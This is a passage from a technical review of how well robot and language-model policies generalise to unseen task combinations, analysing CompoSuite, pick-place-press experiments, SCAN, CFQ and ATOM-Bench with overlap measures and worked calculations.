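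A split that looks harder has the same weakness. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* holds out every task that pairs the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object, but each of these tasks differs from three training tasks only in the obstacle. An agent that ignores obstacles could reuse the solutions to those three tasks, even though the pair is new.

This explanation is in some tension with the R² of 0.19. If the shared agent simply copied obstacle neighbours, it should have succeeded and failed on much the same tasks as their policies. The explanation is compatible with the low R² if the agent copied on only some tasks, or if most of the variation in its scores was due to chance. The published averages cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a task-by-task comparison might.

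Changing the description also creates an input that never occurred in training, such as joint readings from a Jaco arm paired with a description that names the IIWA. Some of the drop may come from this mismatch, just as random sentences disturbed π0.5 on tasks where it hardly needed the instruction. The drop therefore probably overstates how different the required behaviours are.

The single-task agents avoid this problem because they have no task description to contradict. One could measure behavioural similarity directly by running the agent trained to push a box with the Panda arm on the task of pushing a plate with the same arm. The agents of 2022 would have given only a rough estimate, because their success rates were about 40% even on their own tasks.

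### Training on a single pick-and-place task

In one version of CompoSuite's harsh split, the agents trained on one pick-and-place task and 55 tasks with other objectives, and were tested on the other 63 pick-and-place tasks.

The shared agent succeeded in 9% of attempts and the modular agent in 1%. Mendez and colleagues then split the shared agent's results by whether the test task had a part in common with the one pick-and-place task from training:

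| Part | Success when the test task shares it | Success when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 30% | 3% |
| Object | 14% | 8% |
| Obstacle | 14% | 8% |

Only 15 of the 63 test tasks use the same arm as the training task, but they account for about three quarters of the successes. Tasks with the same object or obstacle as the training task differ little in success rate from the other tasks, relative to the variation between training runs.

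The agent succeeded mainly with the arm on which it had learned its one pick-and-place solution, which it could reuse there. It had practised the other three objectives with the other arms, so if it had learned to pick and place separately from learning to control a particular arm, it could have combined the two. One would expect this result if the agent was reusing its solution to a similar task. The result also agrees with the finding that a wrong arm in the description reduced performance the most.

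The split is severe, however, because one example of pick and place does not determine which features of the solution belong to the objective and which to the arm. An agent that could separate them with a few more examples would also fail here. The result shows that the shared agent's success in this split depended on task similarity, but the same network might behave differently after training on 224 tasks.

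Mendez and colleagues could conclude that the shared agent's success on held-out tasks did not closely follow its success on those tasks' best neighbours, and that its behaviour depended on the arm, object and objective in the description. These findings do not establish that the agent exploited the compositional structure. In fact, because more training tasks did not improve its performance, Mendez and colleagues suggest that it reserved separate capacity for different tasks instead of sharing knowledge between them.

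The modular agent provides the study's best evidence of recombination, although its designers had supplied the division into parts. It assembles a new network for every held-out combination, so it has no complete solution to retrieve. It could still imitate its solution to a similar training task if, for example, all its obstacle modules produced nearly the same output. But its success fell more than the shared agent's when the task description was wrong, and it reached 88% on held-out tasks after training on 224 tasks.

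### The same splits with recorded data

Hussing and colleagues repeated the comparison with recorded data, which makes it easier to separate learning the training tasks from generalising beyond them. They used behavioural cloning and implicit Q-learning, an offline method that uses the reward scores to favour better actions. Each method trained a plain network, similar in role to the shared agent, and a modular one. The recordings came from an expert agent trained to succeed in 90% of attempts on every task. With 224 training tasks and 32 held-out tasks, the results were:

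| Network and method | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, cloning | 87% | 73% |
| Plain, implicit Q-learning | 65% | 68% |
| Modular, cloning | 97% | 88% |
| Modular, implicit Q-learning | 90% | 86% |

The plain network reached 73% on held-out tasks, compared with 41% for the shared agent in 2022. All four policies kept most or all of their training success on new combinations. This suggests that the large gap between the shared and modular agents in 2022 came mostly from differences in how well they learned the training tasks, and much less from differences in how well they transferred that learning.

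The recordings may have made the transfer easier. Hussing and colleagues collected the expert data with a modular agent that had trained on all 256 tasks, including those they later held out. The agent used the same arm module for all tasks with the same arm. A network that imitates the agent could learn regularities that come from its design, and a modular network may be particularly well suited to doing so. Repeating the tests with recordings from 256 separately trained agents would show how much this matters.

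The harsh split gives a very different picture. The next table combines the 2022 results with those from cloning expert recordings. In every row, the policy trained on 56 tasks, of which only one included the part named on the left:

| Part with one training task | Shared agent, 2022 | Modular agent, 2022 | Plain network, cloning | Modular network, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
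| Pick and place | 9% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| Hollow box | 9% | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| Wall before the object | 3% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

The plain network solved 88% to 95% of its training tasks in these experiments, so failure to learn those tasks no longer explains its failure on new ones. The modular network did better on held-out tasks but still failed in at least three quarters of attempts. Hussing and colleagues conclude that these methods need data that includes every part in many varied combinations.

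In the last row, training on other obstacles led to almost no success with the wall, which is hard to square with the idea that the same movement works whatever the obstacle. Agents probably learn a route that clears every obstacle only when enough of their training tasks require one. Two tasks can therefore be behaviourally similar for an agent trained on 224 tasks and dissimilar for one trained on 56. Training on fewer tasks also lowers success in general, since the shared agent of 2022 reached only 18% after 56 tasks chosen at random.

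Hussing and colleagues also tried to test composition by varying the quality of the recordings. They combined expert data for 76 tasks with data for 148 tasks from agents early in training, which succeeded about 1% of the time. The 76 expert tasks included all 16 parts equally often. A policy that separated the parts could, in principle, learn to grasp an object well from one expert task and to control an arm well from another, and then solve tasks for which it had only poor recordings or none.

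For comparison, they trained the same methods on recordings that succeeded about 30% of the time on every task. The two datasets have similar average success, but the plain networks did much worse with the mixture:

| Network and method | Held-out success, 30% recordings for every task | Held-out success, expert and early recordings mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, cloning | 21% | 7% |
| Plain, implicit Q-learning | 24% | 7% |
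| Modular, cloning | 22% | 17% |
| Modular, implicit Q-learning | 38% | 18% |

They suggest that the plain networks learned something like an "average" policy instead of extracting the structure and specialising it to each task. The results on the training tasks fit at least as well with the networks imitating each task's recordings separately, good or bad. If the plain cloning network had done as well on the 76 expert tasks as it did when all its data came from experts, and failed on the other 148, it would have solved 30% of its training tasks, close to the 29% it did solve.

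On held-out tasks, such a network would have mostly poor solutions to copy, because two thirds of the training tasks had poor recordings. Averaging could also produce the low scores on these tasks. In either case, the plain networks show little sign of having recombined skills from the expert tasks. The modular networks' higher scores suggest some recombination, although results with implicit Q-learning varied considerably between runs.

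### Generating data for new combinations

In December 2025, Pham and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model to generate recordings for tasks that had none, then trained a separate policy for each new task on the generated recordings. Their main experiment used the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm. They trained the generator on expert recordings of 14 tasks and tested policies on 32 others.

The generator is a transformer, a network that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others. It has a separate encoder for each part of a task but, unlike the modular agent, no preset order in which information flows between the parts. Pham and colleagues also trained a policy directly with this architecture. On held-out tasks, it succeeded about twice as often as a policy with the hand-designed modules of 2022, so better knowledge of the parts did not require a better hand-designed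 structure.

They then improved the generator in rounds. In each round, they generated recordings for the new tasks, trained policies on them and ran the policies in the simulator. If a policy's success rate passed a threshold, initially 80%, they added its generated recordings to the generator's training data. After four rounds, average success had risen by 22 percentage points to 55%, and the policies had solved almost every test task at least once.

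The held-out tasks influenced training, so the 55% is not zero-shot success in the usual sense. The results of trial runs on those tasks determined which generated recordings entered the next round, although the runs did not directly update any weights and the generator had no real recordings of the tasks.

Pham and colleagues also kept the best policy for each task, both across rounds and across evaluations within a round. Each evaluation consisted of only ten attempts, so the scores were noisy, and selecting the highest of several noisy scores can overstate success. If a policy with a true success rate of 30% went through ten such evaluations, its best score would average about 53%. Average success in the individual rounds rose too, so the improvement does not come only from keeping old high scores. The initial scores, before any feedback from the new tasks, are still the fairer measure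 of generalisation.

None of the methods compared runs a similar training task's policy on the new task. The advantage over a generator without separate encoders shows that dividing the input into parts helped, but it doesn't show how many test tasks could have been solved by copying such a policy. The improvement was largest on tasks that had some success in the first round. It would be useful to know whether these were also the tasks most similar to the 14 training tasks.

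The researchers examined which parts of the input influenced the generator's output. The generator attended most to the arm's state, followed by the goal, the object and the obstacle. The obstacle also came last in the wrong-description check, although the two results are only loosely comparable. Every task in this experiment used the same arm, so the measurement concerns the arm's position and movement, not which arm it is.

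Another experiment used the whole of CompoSuite and varied the number of training tasks from 56 to 224, keeping the same 32 test tasks. The generator was a plain network without separate encoders. Pham and colleagues trained policies on its output and compared their total reward with that of policies trained on real recordings of the test tasks. With more than 182 training tasks, the average shortfall in reward was below 15%. Generalisation was still good with 98 tasks, but with 56 the shortfall rose steeply, and the researchers describe the model as unable to generalise meaningfully.

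They use this result to justify testing composition with sparse training data, where a plain network fails and an architecture built around the parts can help more. The result also means that a high score on the usual split of 224 and 32 tasks is weak evidence for a compositional design, since a plain network can do well there too. The plain network's decline with fewer training tasks does not show how it succeeded with more, because removing tasks leaves both fewer combinations from which to learn each part and fewer similar tasks to copy.

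## Measuring how much of a held-out task was seen in training

The list of training tasks is enough to calculate how much of a held-out task a policy has practised. This amount varies so much between splits that the label "unseen combination" is nearly uninformative by itself.

### Counting neighbours on CompoSuite

Each of CompoSuite's 256 tasks has 12 neighbours. If researchers pick n of the other 255 tasks at random for training, a held-out task has 12 × n/255 trained neighbours on average. This average is 10.5 when n is 224 and 2.6 when n is 56.

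The same split determines which groups of parts the policy has met together. Suppose the held-out task is to put a plate on the shelf with the Jaco arm and a wall in front of the goal. The Jaco arm, the plate and the shelf occur together in four tasks, one for each obstacle. One of these is the held-out task, and the other three are neighbours that differ from it only in the obstacle. The policy has met this group of three only if at least one of those neighbours is in training. With 224 training tasks, 31 of the other 255 tasks are missing from training, so the chance that all three neighbours are missing is

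(31/255) × (30/254) × (29/253) ≈ 0.0016

With 56 training tasks, 199 are missing and the chance is 0.47.

| For an average held-out task | 224 training tasks | 56 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained neighbours (of 12) | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Chance that a given pair of its parts occurred together | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Chance that a given group of three did | 99.8% | 53% |
| Chance that all four groups of three did | 99.3% | 7% |
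| Chance that all four parts did | 0% | 0% |

Only the last row determines whether a task counts as a held-out combination, and that row is the same for both splits. With 224 training tasks, the policy has usually trained on every combination of a held-out task's parts except the full set of four, and it has ten or eleven similar training tasks to copy from. With 56, it has usually trained on all the pairs but only about half of the groups of three.

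If three parts of a held-out four-part task occurred together in a training task, that training task differs from the held-out task in only one part. Coverage of three-part groups and similarity to training tasks therefore increase together, so a rise in success with more training tasks cannot be attributed to one rather than the other.

The harsh split trains on one IIWA task and 55 tasks with other arms. A held-out IIWA task has about one trained neighbour on average, and that neighbour usually has a different arm. The chance that a given pair such as "IIWA, plate" occurred in training is 24%. This split has as many training tasks as the 56-task random split, but it leaves out most of the pairs that involve the IIWA arm.

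These counts treat all neighbours alike, because they measure overlap in the task descriptions and not behavioural similarity.

### Pick, place and press

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, a Berkeley study published in July 2026, deliberately varied this overlap. In its main task, a simulated arm picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which gives 64 combinations. The policy is a transformer that receives camera images, the robot's state and one input for each part of the instruction. A motion planner supplied the demonstrations.

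The researchers trained policies on different numbers of tasks, always including every object, container and button at least once. They kept the total number of demonstrations constant, so training on more tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each. The loss in this table measures how far the policy's predictions are from the planner's actions:

| Training tasks (of 64) | Loss on training tasks | Loss on held-out tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
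|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.29% |

All three policies fit their training tasks about equally well, and each was trained on all the parts. They differed in how many combinations of those parts appeared in training.

To find out which combinations help, the researchers counted how many of each held-out task's three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurred in training. Among policies trained on the same number of tasks, success generally rose with this seen pair count, most clearly with 12 training tasks or fewer.

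That pattern alone would also fit copying. With three parts, a pair that occurred in training implies a trained neighbour, so a task with a higher count has neighbours that differ from it in more of its parts. The best evidence against copying comes from a training set that the researchers designed so that every pair occurs exactly once. Such an orthogonal set needs only 16 of the 64 tasks. Here is one way to build it, with the button for each training task in the cell:

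| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | button 1 | button 2 | button 3 | button 4 |
| Object 2 | button 2 | button 3 | button 4 | button 1 |
| Object 3 | button 3 | button 4 | button 1 | button 2 |
| Object 4 | button 4 | button 1 | button 2 | button 3 |

Suppose the held-out task is object 1, container 1, button 2. It has exactly three trained neighbours, and copying any of them gets one step wrong:

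- object 1, container 1, button 1: the robot presses the wrong button
- object 1, container 2, button 2: the robot uses the wrong container
- object 2, container 1, button 2: the robot picks up the wrong object

The same is true of all 48 held-out tasks, so a policy that copies whole tasks would solve none of them. The trained policy succeeded in 78.2% of attempts, so it must have combined steps from different training tasks, for example by picking and placing as in the first neighbour and pressing the button as in the second.

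For comparison, a policy trained on all 64 tasks, with none held out, succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. This suggests that leaving out three quarters of the combinations barely lowered the success rate at this total number of demonstrations. When demonstrations were scarce, the orthogonal set did better than the full set, presumably because it had four times as many demonstrations per task.

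This is good evidence of an undemanding kind of recombination. What to grasp depends only on the task's object, and what to press depends only on its button. How to release the object may depend on both the object and the container, and the route to the button may depend on where the container is. Each step involves at most two of these parts, and training included every pair. The policy could therefore succeed by following one familiar task and switching to another partway through, which is a simple form of sequential composition. According to the study, longer tasks may require training that covers larger groups of parts.

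A simpler setup in the same study has four objects, four containers and no buttons, which gives 16 tasks. Each task is a single object-container pair, so the policy never trains on the pair in a held-out task. Its success rate on held-out tasks still levelled off after training on around eight tasks, at about the rate reached by training on all 16. Training on a pair is therefore not always necessary for succeeding at it. It probably matters less for an object and a container, where the movement for one hardly depends on the other, than for an arm and an object in CompoSuite.

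The researchers also collected human demonstrations for 27 combinations of an object, a container and a place to put the container. They trained a policy on an orthogonal set of nine and recorded 11.67% success on those nine tasks and 12.96% on the other 18. The rates are close, but a policy that fails about seven times in eight on its training tasks has learned too little for this to be strong support.

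### What the bound explains

The study motivates its focus on coverage with a limit on how much worse a policy can do in testing than in training. Let l be the instruction, lᵢ one of its parts and l₋ᵢ the remaining parts. Let z be what the robot observes and a the action. If p is the distribution in training, q the distribution in testing and M the largest possible loss, then

|test loss − training loss| ≤ M × (A + B + C)

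| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ | whether a part is more or less common in testing than in training |
| B | average of ‖q(l₋ᵢ \| lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ \| lᵢ)‖ | whether a part occurs with different partners |
| C | average of ‖q(z, a \| l) − p(z, a \| l)‖ | whether the same instruction leads to different situations and actions |

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. In the proof, the probability of each recorded moment is a product of three factors: the probability of the part, the probability of its partners given the part, and the probability of the situation and action given the whole instruction. The proof then replaces the training version of each factor with the test version, one at a time. Each replacement changes the average loss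 by at most M times the difference in that factor.

The bound is correct, but it cannot explain the jump from 0.83% to around 80%. If the test covers all 64 tasks equally, each object occurs with 16 combinations of container and button. The four training tasks cover one of these combinations per object, so B is 1.875. The orthogonal set covers four per object, and B is still 1.5. Both values put the limit above M, which is already the most that two losses between 0 and M can differ. B compares complete sets of partners, so covering every pair lowers it only slightly. The evidence that pairs were enough here comes from the experiments.

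### One demonstration of every task

If a training set has only four tasks but includes every object, container and button, each object appears with only one container and one button. The policy can then identify the task from any one of these three parts, so training doesn't require it to use the other two. One policy trained this way succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the other 60 tasks. After further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7% of attempts at the same 60.

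They report this as out-of-distribution success, but by then the policy had trained on every task in the test, so none was still a held-out combination. The result instead supports the conclusion that the policy had learned useful movements but lacked a reliable link between the instruction and the movements. A new network trained from scratch with the same total budget did much worse, so the earlier training clearly helped.

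Another comparison in the study is closer to a held-out test. The researchers continued training with one or two demonstrations of each task in the orthogonal set, leaving at least 44 of the 60 tasks without demonstrations. This training led to higher success than the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen tasks, even when the random selection covered twice as many tasks.

### When one step depends on another

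The Berkeley researchers also built a task in which one part of the instruction changes what another part requires, which doesn't happen in the steps so far. The robot puts one object into a container of its choice and then a second object into a named container, and the two containers must differ. Where it can put the first object therefore depends on which container is named for the second.

They trained every policy on 12 of 36 such tasks, but varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and named container those tasks covered, from all 12 down to 4. Policies trained on more of these pairs succeeded more often on held-out tasks and put both objects in the same container less often. Because the number of training tasks stayed the same, this is cleaner evidence that seeing particular combinations helps than a comparison of policies trained on 4 tasks with policies trained on 16.

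The researchers also tried a policy that receives only the word for the current step, with a program tracking which step that is. On pick, place and press, it generalised well from few training tasks because the irrelevant words could not affect it. On the task with two containers, it could choose the first container correctly only by chance, because it had not yet received the name of the second. Withholding the other words therefore helps only when the current step does not depend on them.

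### The same problem in language research

Researchers on language models met this problem years earlier. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. The best of their recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, scored 99.8% on new commands after training on a random 80% of the set. They then held out commands in other ways:

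| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random 80% | the rest | 99.8% |
| those needing up to 22 actions | those needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, and all commands without it | "jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The last two rows show similar-looking tests that overlap with training to different degrees. In training, the network had produced left turns many times for commands such as "walk left", but had produced a jump only for the command "jump". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. CompoSuite's harsh split resembles the "jump" test because it also includes a part in only one training task.

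Lake and Baroni also measured overlap in the random splits of SCAN. When they trained a network on 2% of the commands, accuracy was about 54%. Most test commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and all of these shorter commands occurred in training, eight times on average. With 1% of the commands, all but one still occurred, four times on average, but accuracy was only about 5%. Having both halves in the training data was therefore not enough, and how often they occurred seems to have mattered a great deal. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

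Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned the overlap into a number. They call the basic elements of an example atoms and the combinations of these elements compounds. A good test should have the same atoms as training in similar proportions but very different compounds. If a compound k makes up a share pₖ of the compounds in training and qₖ of those in the test, the compound divergence is

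D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if training and test have no compounds in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, and Keysers and colleagues keep the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

A simplified version, with pairs as the only compounds, works for the pick, place and press tasks. Four training tasks contain 12 different pairs, so each has a share of 1/12. The other 60 tasks contain 180 pairs, counting repeats. Each of the 12 familiar pairs occurs three times among them, a share of 1/60. The unfamiliar pairs add nothing to the sum, because their pₖ is 0. This gives

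D = 1 − 12 × (1/12)^0.1 × (1/60)^0.9 = 1 − 0.2^0.9 ≈ 0.77

With the orthogonal set, each of the 48 possible pairs has a share of 1/48 in both training and test, so D is 0. The atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. Held-out success differs greatly between the two sets, from under 1% to 78.2%, and so does D. If the compounds were groups of three instead of pairs, D would be 1 for both sets, so a report of compound divergence has to include the size of the compounds.

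Keysers and colleagues applied the full measure to SCAN and to a new set of 239,357 questions about films and companies, called CFQ, which a network must turn into database queries. They compared random splits with splits that make the compound divergence as large as possible:

| Data and split | Compound divergence | Accuracy of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| CFQ, random | 0.00 | 97–99% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 0.69–0.71 | 15–19% |
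| SCAN, random | 0.05 | about 100% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 0.73–0.74 | 1–6% |

Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%. The follow-up *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the relation between compound divergence and accuracy also held for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

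In one of the splits they compared, none of the query patterns in the test set occurred in training. The split's compound divergence was still only 0.008, because almost all the smaller combinations inside those patterns did occur in training. CompoSuite's random split has the same weakness.

### Overlap for single test items

An average over a whole split can hide large differences between test items. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, found that four language models mostly succeeded and failed on the same items, which suggests that difficulty depends more on the item and the training set than on the model. They predicted it with a simple rule:

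easiness = the minimum, over all small structures in the test item, of the similarity to the closest structure in training

A structure is a few neighbouring symbols in the program the model must write. Under the rule, an item is as hard as its least familiar structure, but a new structure can still be easy if training contained a similar one. Given one item that the models solved and one that they failed, the best version of the rule ranked the failed item as harder 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset.

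The rule could improve the seen pair count for robots. A new pair of the Panda arm and a wall could count as mostly familiar if the arm moves in much the same way around a doorway, and that pair was seen in training. This would combine coverage with behavioural similarity, but measuring the similarity would require running policies on each other's tasks.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, applied the idea to multi-step reasoning. They represented multiplication and other problems as graphs in which each step depends on earlier ones. For each step in a model's worked solution, they checked how often the same step, with everything leading up to it, had occurred in training. Partial computations from correct answers had occurred much more often than those from incorrect answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it was nearly perfect on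 problems of the sizes seen in training but failed on larger ones.

The researchers conclude that the models matched fragments of familiar solutions instead of applying a general procedure. The frequencies are only correlational evidence for this. Problems with many zeros, for example, may be easier and also contain more common fragments, and the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the study is now useful mainly as an example of how to check each answer for overlap with the training data.

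### What later experiments add

Later experiments with small networks control the overlap more tightly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained transformers on problems of the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where both functions are random tables. The tables contain no arithmetic or other regularity to learn, so a network can solve a new problem only by treating two (x₁, x₂) pairs as interchangeable. It might learn, for example, that two pairs give the same answer with some third input, and then predict that they give the same answer with every other third input.

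Chang and colleagues counted how many such shared contexts supported each test item. Accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50) on items with none, however long training lasted. It rose faster and higher on items with more shared contexts, but a single one was not enough in practice. This agrees with the SCAN results for training on 1% and 2% of the commands. The finding suggests recording how often each pair occurred in a robot policy's training data, rather than only whether it occurred.

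However, a network does not always need high overlap to do well on held-out tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks on tasks that combine a few modules from a larger stock. With enough tasks and a large enough network, the networks did well on held-out combinations, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The same pattern appeared in a grid world where the network had to learn policies for combined reward functions. This counts against the idea that ordinary networks can only memorise tasks, since a network that stored each task separately would need to train on nearly all of them.

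Redhardt and colleagues could also decode the modules of a held-out task from the internal activity of successful networks, which is some structural evidence of composition. But in the main family of tasks, the modules are combined as a weighted sum before a single further step, which favours networks that combine modules by adding them.

The training tasks in these experiments still had to cover every module, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. The same requirement applies in the dish example, where a policy that adds needs at least one training task that links the two halves of the grid.

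In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to recognise pairs of properties such as colour and shape. More images of the same pairs did not improve accuracy on new pairs, but training on more distinct pairs did. They also prove that two combinations per property are enough to generalise to new ones if the network already represents an image as a sum of its properties. The networks learned to represent images this way only when the training data were highly diverse.

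*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of more than 45% on real robots, with a tenth to a fifth of the demonstrations, by choosing combinations of object, position and surroundings in successive rounds. This supports planning which combinations to cover, although the comparison does not separate the effect of coverage from the effect of collecting data in rounds.

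### Reporting success by overlap

A single success rate on held-out tasks mixes tasks with very different amounts of overlap. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the lists of training and test tasks and reporting, for each group size t, the share of the test tasks' groups that are new. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a definition:

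new share = (groups of t parts in the test but not in training) / (groups of t parts in the test)

In a random split of CompoSuite, the share of a held-out task's groups of four components that did not appear together in training is always 1. For groups of three, the average share is about 0.002 with 224 training tasks and 0.47 with 56. For policies built on pretrained models, these counts give only a lower limit on overlap because they exclude the pretraining data.

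Researchers should then report success separately for tasks with different overlap. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of held-out tasks in each row:

| Trained neighbours | Policy A | Policy B | Copying the closest training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 53% | 60% | 55% |
| 4 or more | 55% | 95% | 90% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 48% |

The two policies have the same average, but A does about as well without trained neighbours as with them, while B depends on them. On a random CompoSuite split with 224 training tasks, about 99% of held-out tasks have at least eight trained neighbours. Such a split would test almost only the conditions in the third row, where B looks far better than A and copying does nearly as well as B.

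A success rate that rises with overlap does not by itself prove that a policy copies, because overlap can also help a policy that recombines parts learn how those parts interact. The copying column helps to distinguish the two. If B had reached 95% where copying reached only 20%, its dependence on neighbours would need an explanation other than copying.

Varying overlap properly requires training sets designed for the purpose, and CompoSuite allows a simple one. Researchers can number the four choices for each part from 0 to 3 and keep only the 64 tasks whose four numbers add up to a multiple of 4. Changing a single part breaks this rule, so no two of the 64 tasks are neighbours. If researchers train on a random 48 of them and test on the other 16, no test task has a trained neighbour, but any pair of its parts has about a 99% chance of having appeared in training.

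They could then train a second policy on 48 tasks chosen at random from the 240 outside the test set. The same 16 test tasks would have 2.4 trained neighbours on average, while the chance that training included a given pair would be similar, at about 96%. If the second policy did much better, that would show that it benefits from neighbours, either by copying them or by learning how three parts interact. If both policies performed equally, and well above the copying baseline, having trained on the pairs would be enough to explain their success.

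## Testing the parts and the combination on the same policy

Experimenters can test the same policy on a held-out combination and on its separate skills to tell whether a failure on the combination is a failure to recombine. Suppose the task is "key in dish 1" and the key ends up on the table. The robot may be bad at gripping keys, or it may have misread the instruction. It has failed to recombine only if it can grip keys and find dish 1 in other tasks but can't do both here.

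### ATOM-Bench

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test on physical robots. It distinguishes motor skills, such as pushing, stacking and pouring, from instruction skills, which involve identifying the right object, number of objects or destination. Thirty tasks each isolate one skill. "Place the bottle upright on the tray" tests a motor skill and leaves little to interpret. "Pick up the largest block and place it onto the tray" tests whether the policy understands size and requires only an easy movement. The 24 held-out tasks combine one or two motor skills with at least two instruction skills, as in "Place the two smallest bottles upright into the tray".

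Half of the tasks are for a single Franka arm and half are for a two-armed robot. The researchers recorded 100 human demonstrations of each single-skill task and none of the combinations. For each robot, they fine-tuned five policies on all 15 of its single-skill tasks together. They then ran each policy ten times on every task for its robot, making 2,700 attempts in total.

Besides full success, they recorded partial progress, P, which is the share of a task's scoring points that the robot achieves. Selecting the correct object might earn one point and reaching the target another. The Atomic Score of a combination X is the average partial progress on its separate skills:

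AS(X) = (1 / |A(X)|) × Σ P(a)

where A(X) is the set of skills that X requires and the sum runs over every skill a in that set. The Compositional Failure Share is

CFS(X) = max(0, AS(X) − P(X)) / (1 − P(X))

The numerator of the ratio is how much better the robot did on the separate skills than on the combination. The denominator is how far its progress on the combination fell short of a perfect score. Wu and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of the failure that weak skills cannot explain.

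On the Franka arm, π0.5 had an average Atomic Score of 83.3% and made 30.4% partial progress on the combinations. These averages give

(0.833 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) ≈ 0.76

or 76%. The published figure is 73.7%, because the researchers calculate the share for each combination and then average the results. The policy fully completed 15.8% of its attempts. These are the results for all five policies on the Franka arm:

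| Policy | Atomic Score | Partial progress on combinations | Full success on combinations | Compositional Failure Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83.3% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 73.7% |
| Motus | 69.3% | 26.5% | 10.8% | 49.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 66.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| LingBot-VLA | 60.3% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 54.5% |
| SmolVLA | 33.3% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 28.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that most of π0.5's remaining failure comes from composition, whereas SmolVLA is still limited by weak skills. However, SmolVLA's low Compositional Failure Share does not show that it composes well. The share cannot exceed the Atomic Score, which it equals when the robot makes no progress on the combination, so SmolVLA's share could not have been above 33.3%, however badly it combined its skills.

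### How often good skills should succeed together

The Atomic Score is an average, but a combination succeeds only if every skill works in the same attempt. If a robot completes each of a task's three steps with probability 0.833, independently of the others, it completes all three with probability 0.833³, or about 58%. It would therefore fail in about 42% of attempts even if it recombined its skills perfectly.

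Partial progress also falls if a failed step ends the attempt. The robot would complete the first step in 83.3% of attempts, the first two in 69.4% and all three in 57.8%. With one point per step, its average progress would be 70.2%, and its Compositional Failure Share would be

(0.833 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702) ≈ 0.44

The measure would thus attribute 44% of the failure to composition even though each skill worked exactly as well in the combination as alone.

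Uneven skills inflate the share further. On the Franka arm, π0.5 averaged 95.7% partial progress on instruction skills but only 56.2% on motor skills. Most combinations have two instruction skills and one motor skill, so the average looks high even if the robot can barely perform the movement. The next table treats these percentages as probabilities of completing a step and puts the weak motor step first:

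| Case | All steps succeed | Partial progress | Compositional Failure Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent steps at 83.3% | 58% | 70% | 44% |
| One step at 56.2%, then two at 95.7% | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| π0.5, as measured | 15.8% | 30.4% | 73.7% |

Much of the 73.7% could therefore come from ordinary errors accumulating over several steps. But π0.5 also did far worse than either baseline, so accumulated errors don't explain everything.

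Full success rates allow a stricter comparison. π0.5 succeeded in 46.2% of attempts at motor tasks and 94.3% at instruction tasks. If successes are independent, a combination of one average motor skill and two average instruction skills should succeed about 41% of the time (0.462 × 0.943 × 0.943).

If each skill works as well in the combination as it does alone, the skills' success rates set limits on the combination's success rate, even if the skills are not independent. The upper limit is the weakest skill's success rate, 46%, which the combination reaches if the failures coincide as often as possible. The lower limit is 100 − 53.8 − 5.7 − 5.7, or about 35%, because the failure rates add up if the failures never coincide. The measured 15.8% is well below 35%, so at least one skill probably worked less well in the combinations. Researchers could report this lower limit next to any success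 rate on combinations, since it requires no assumption about how the failures are related.

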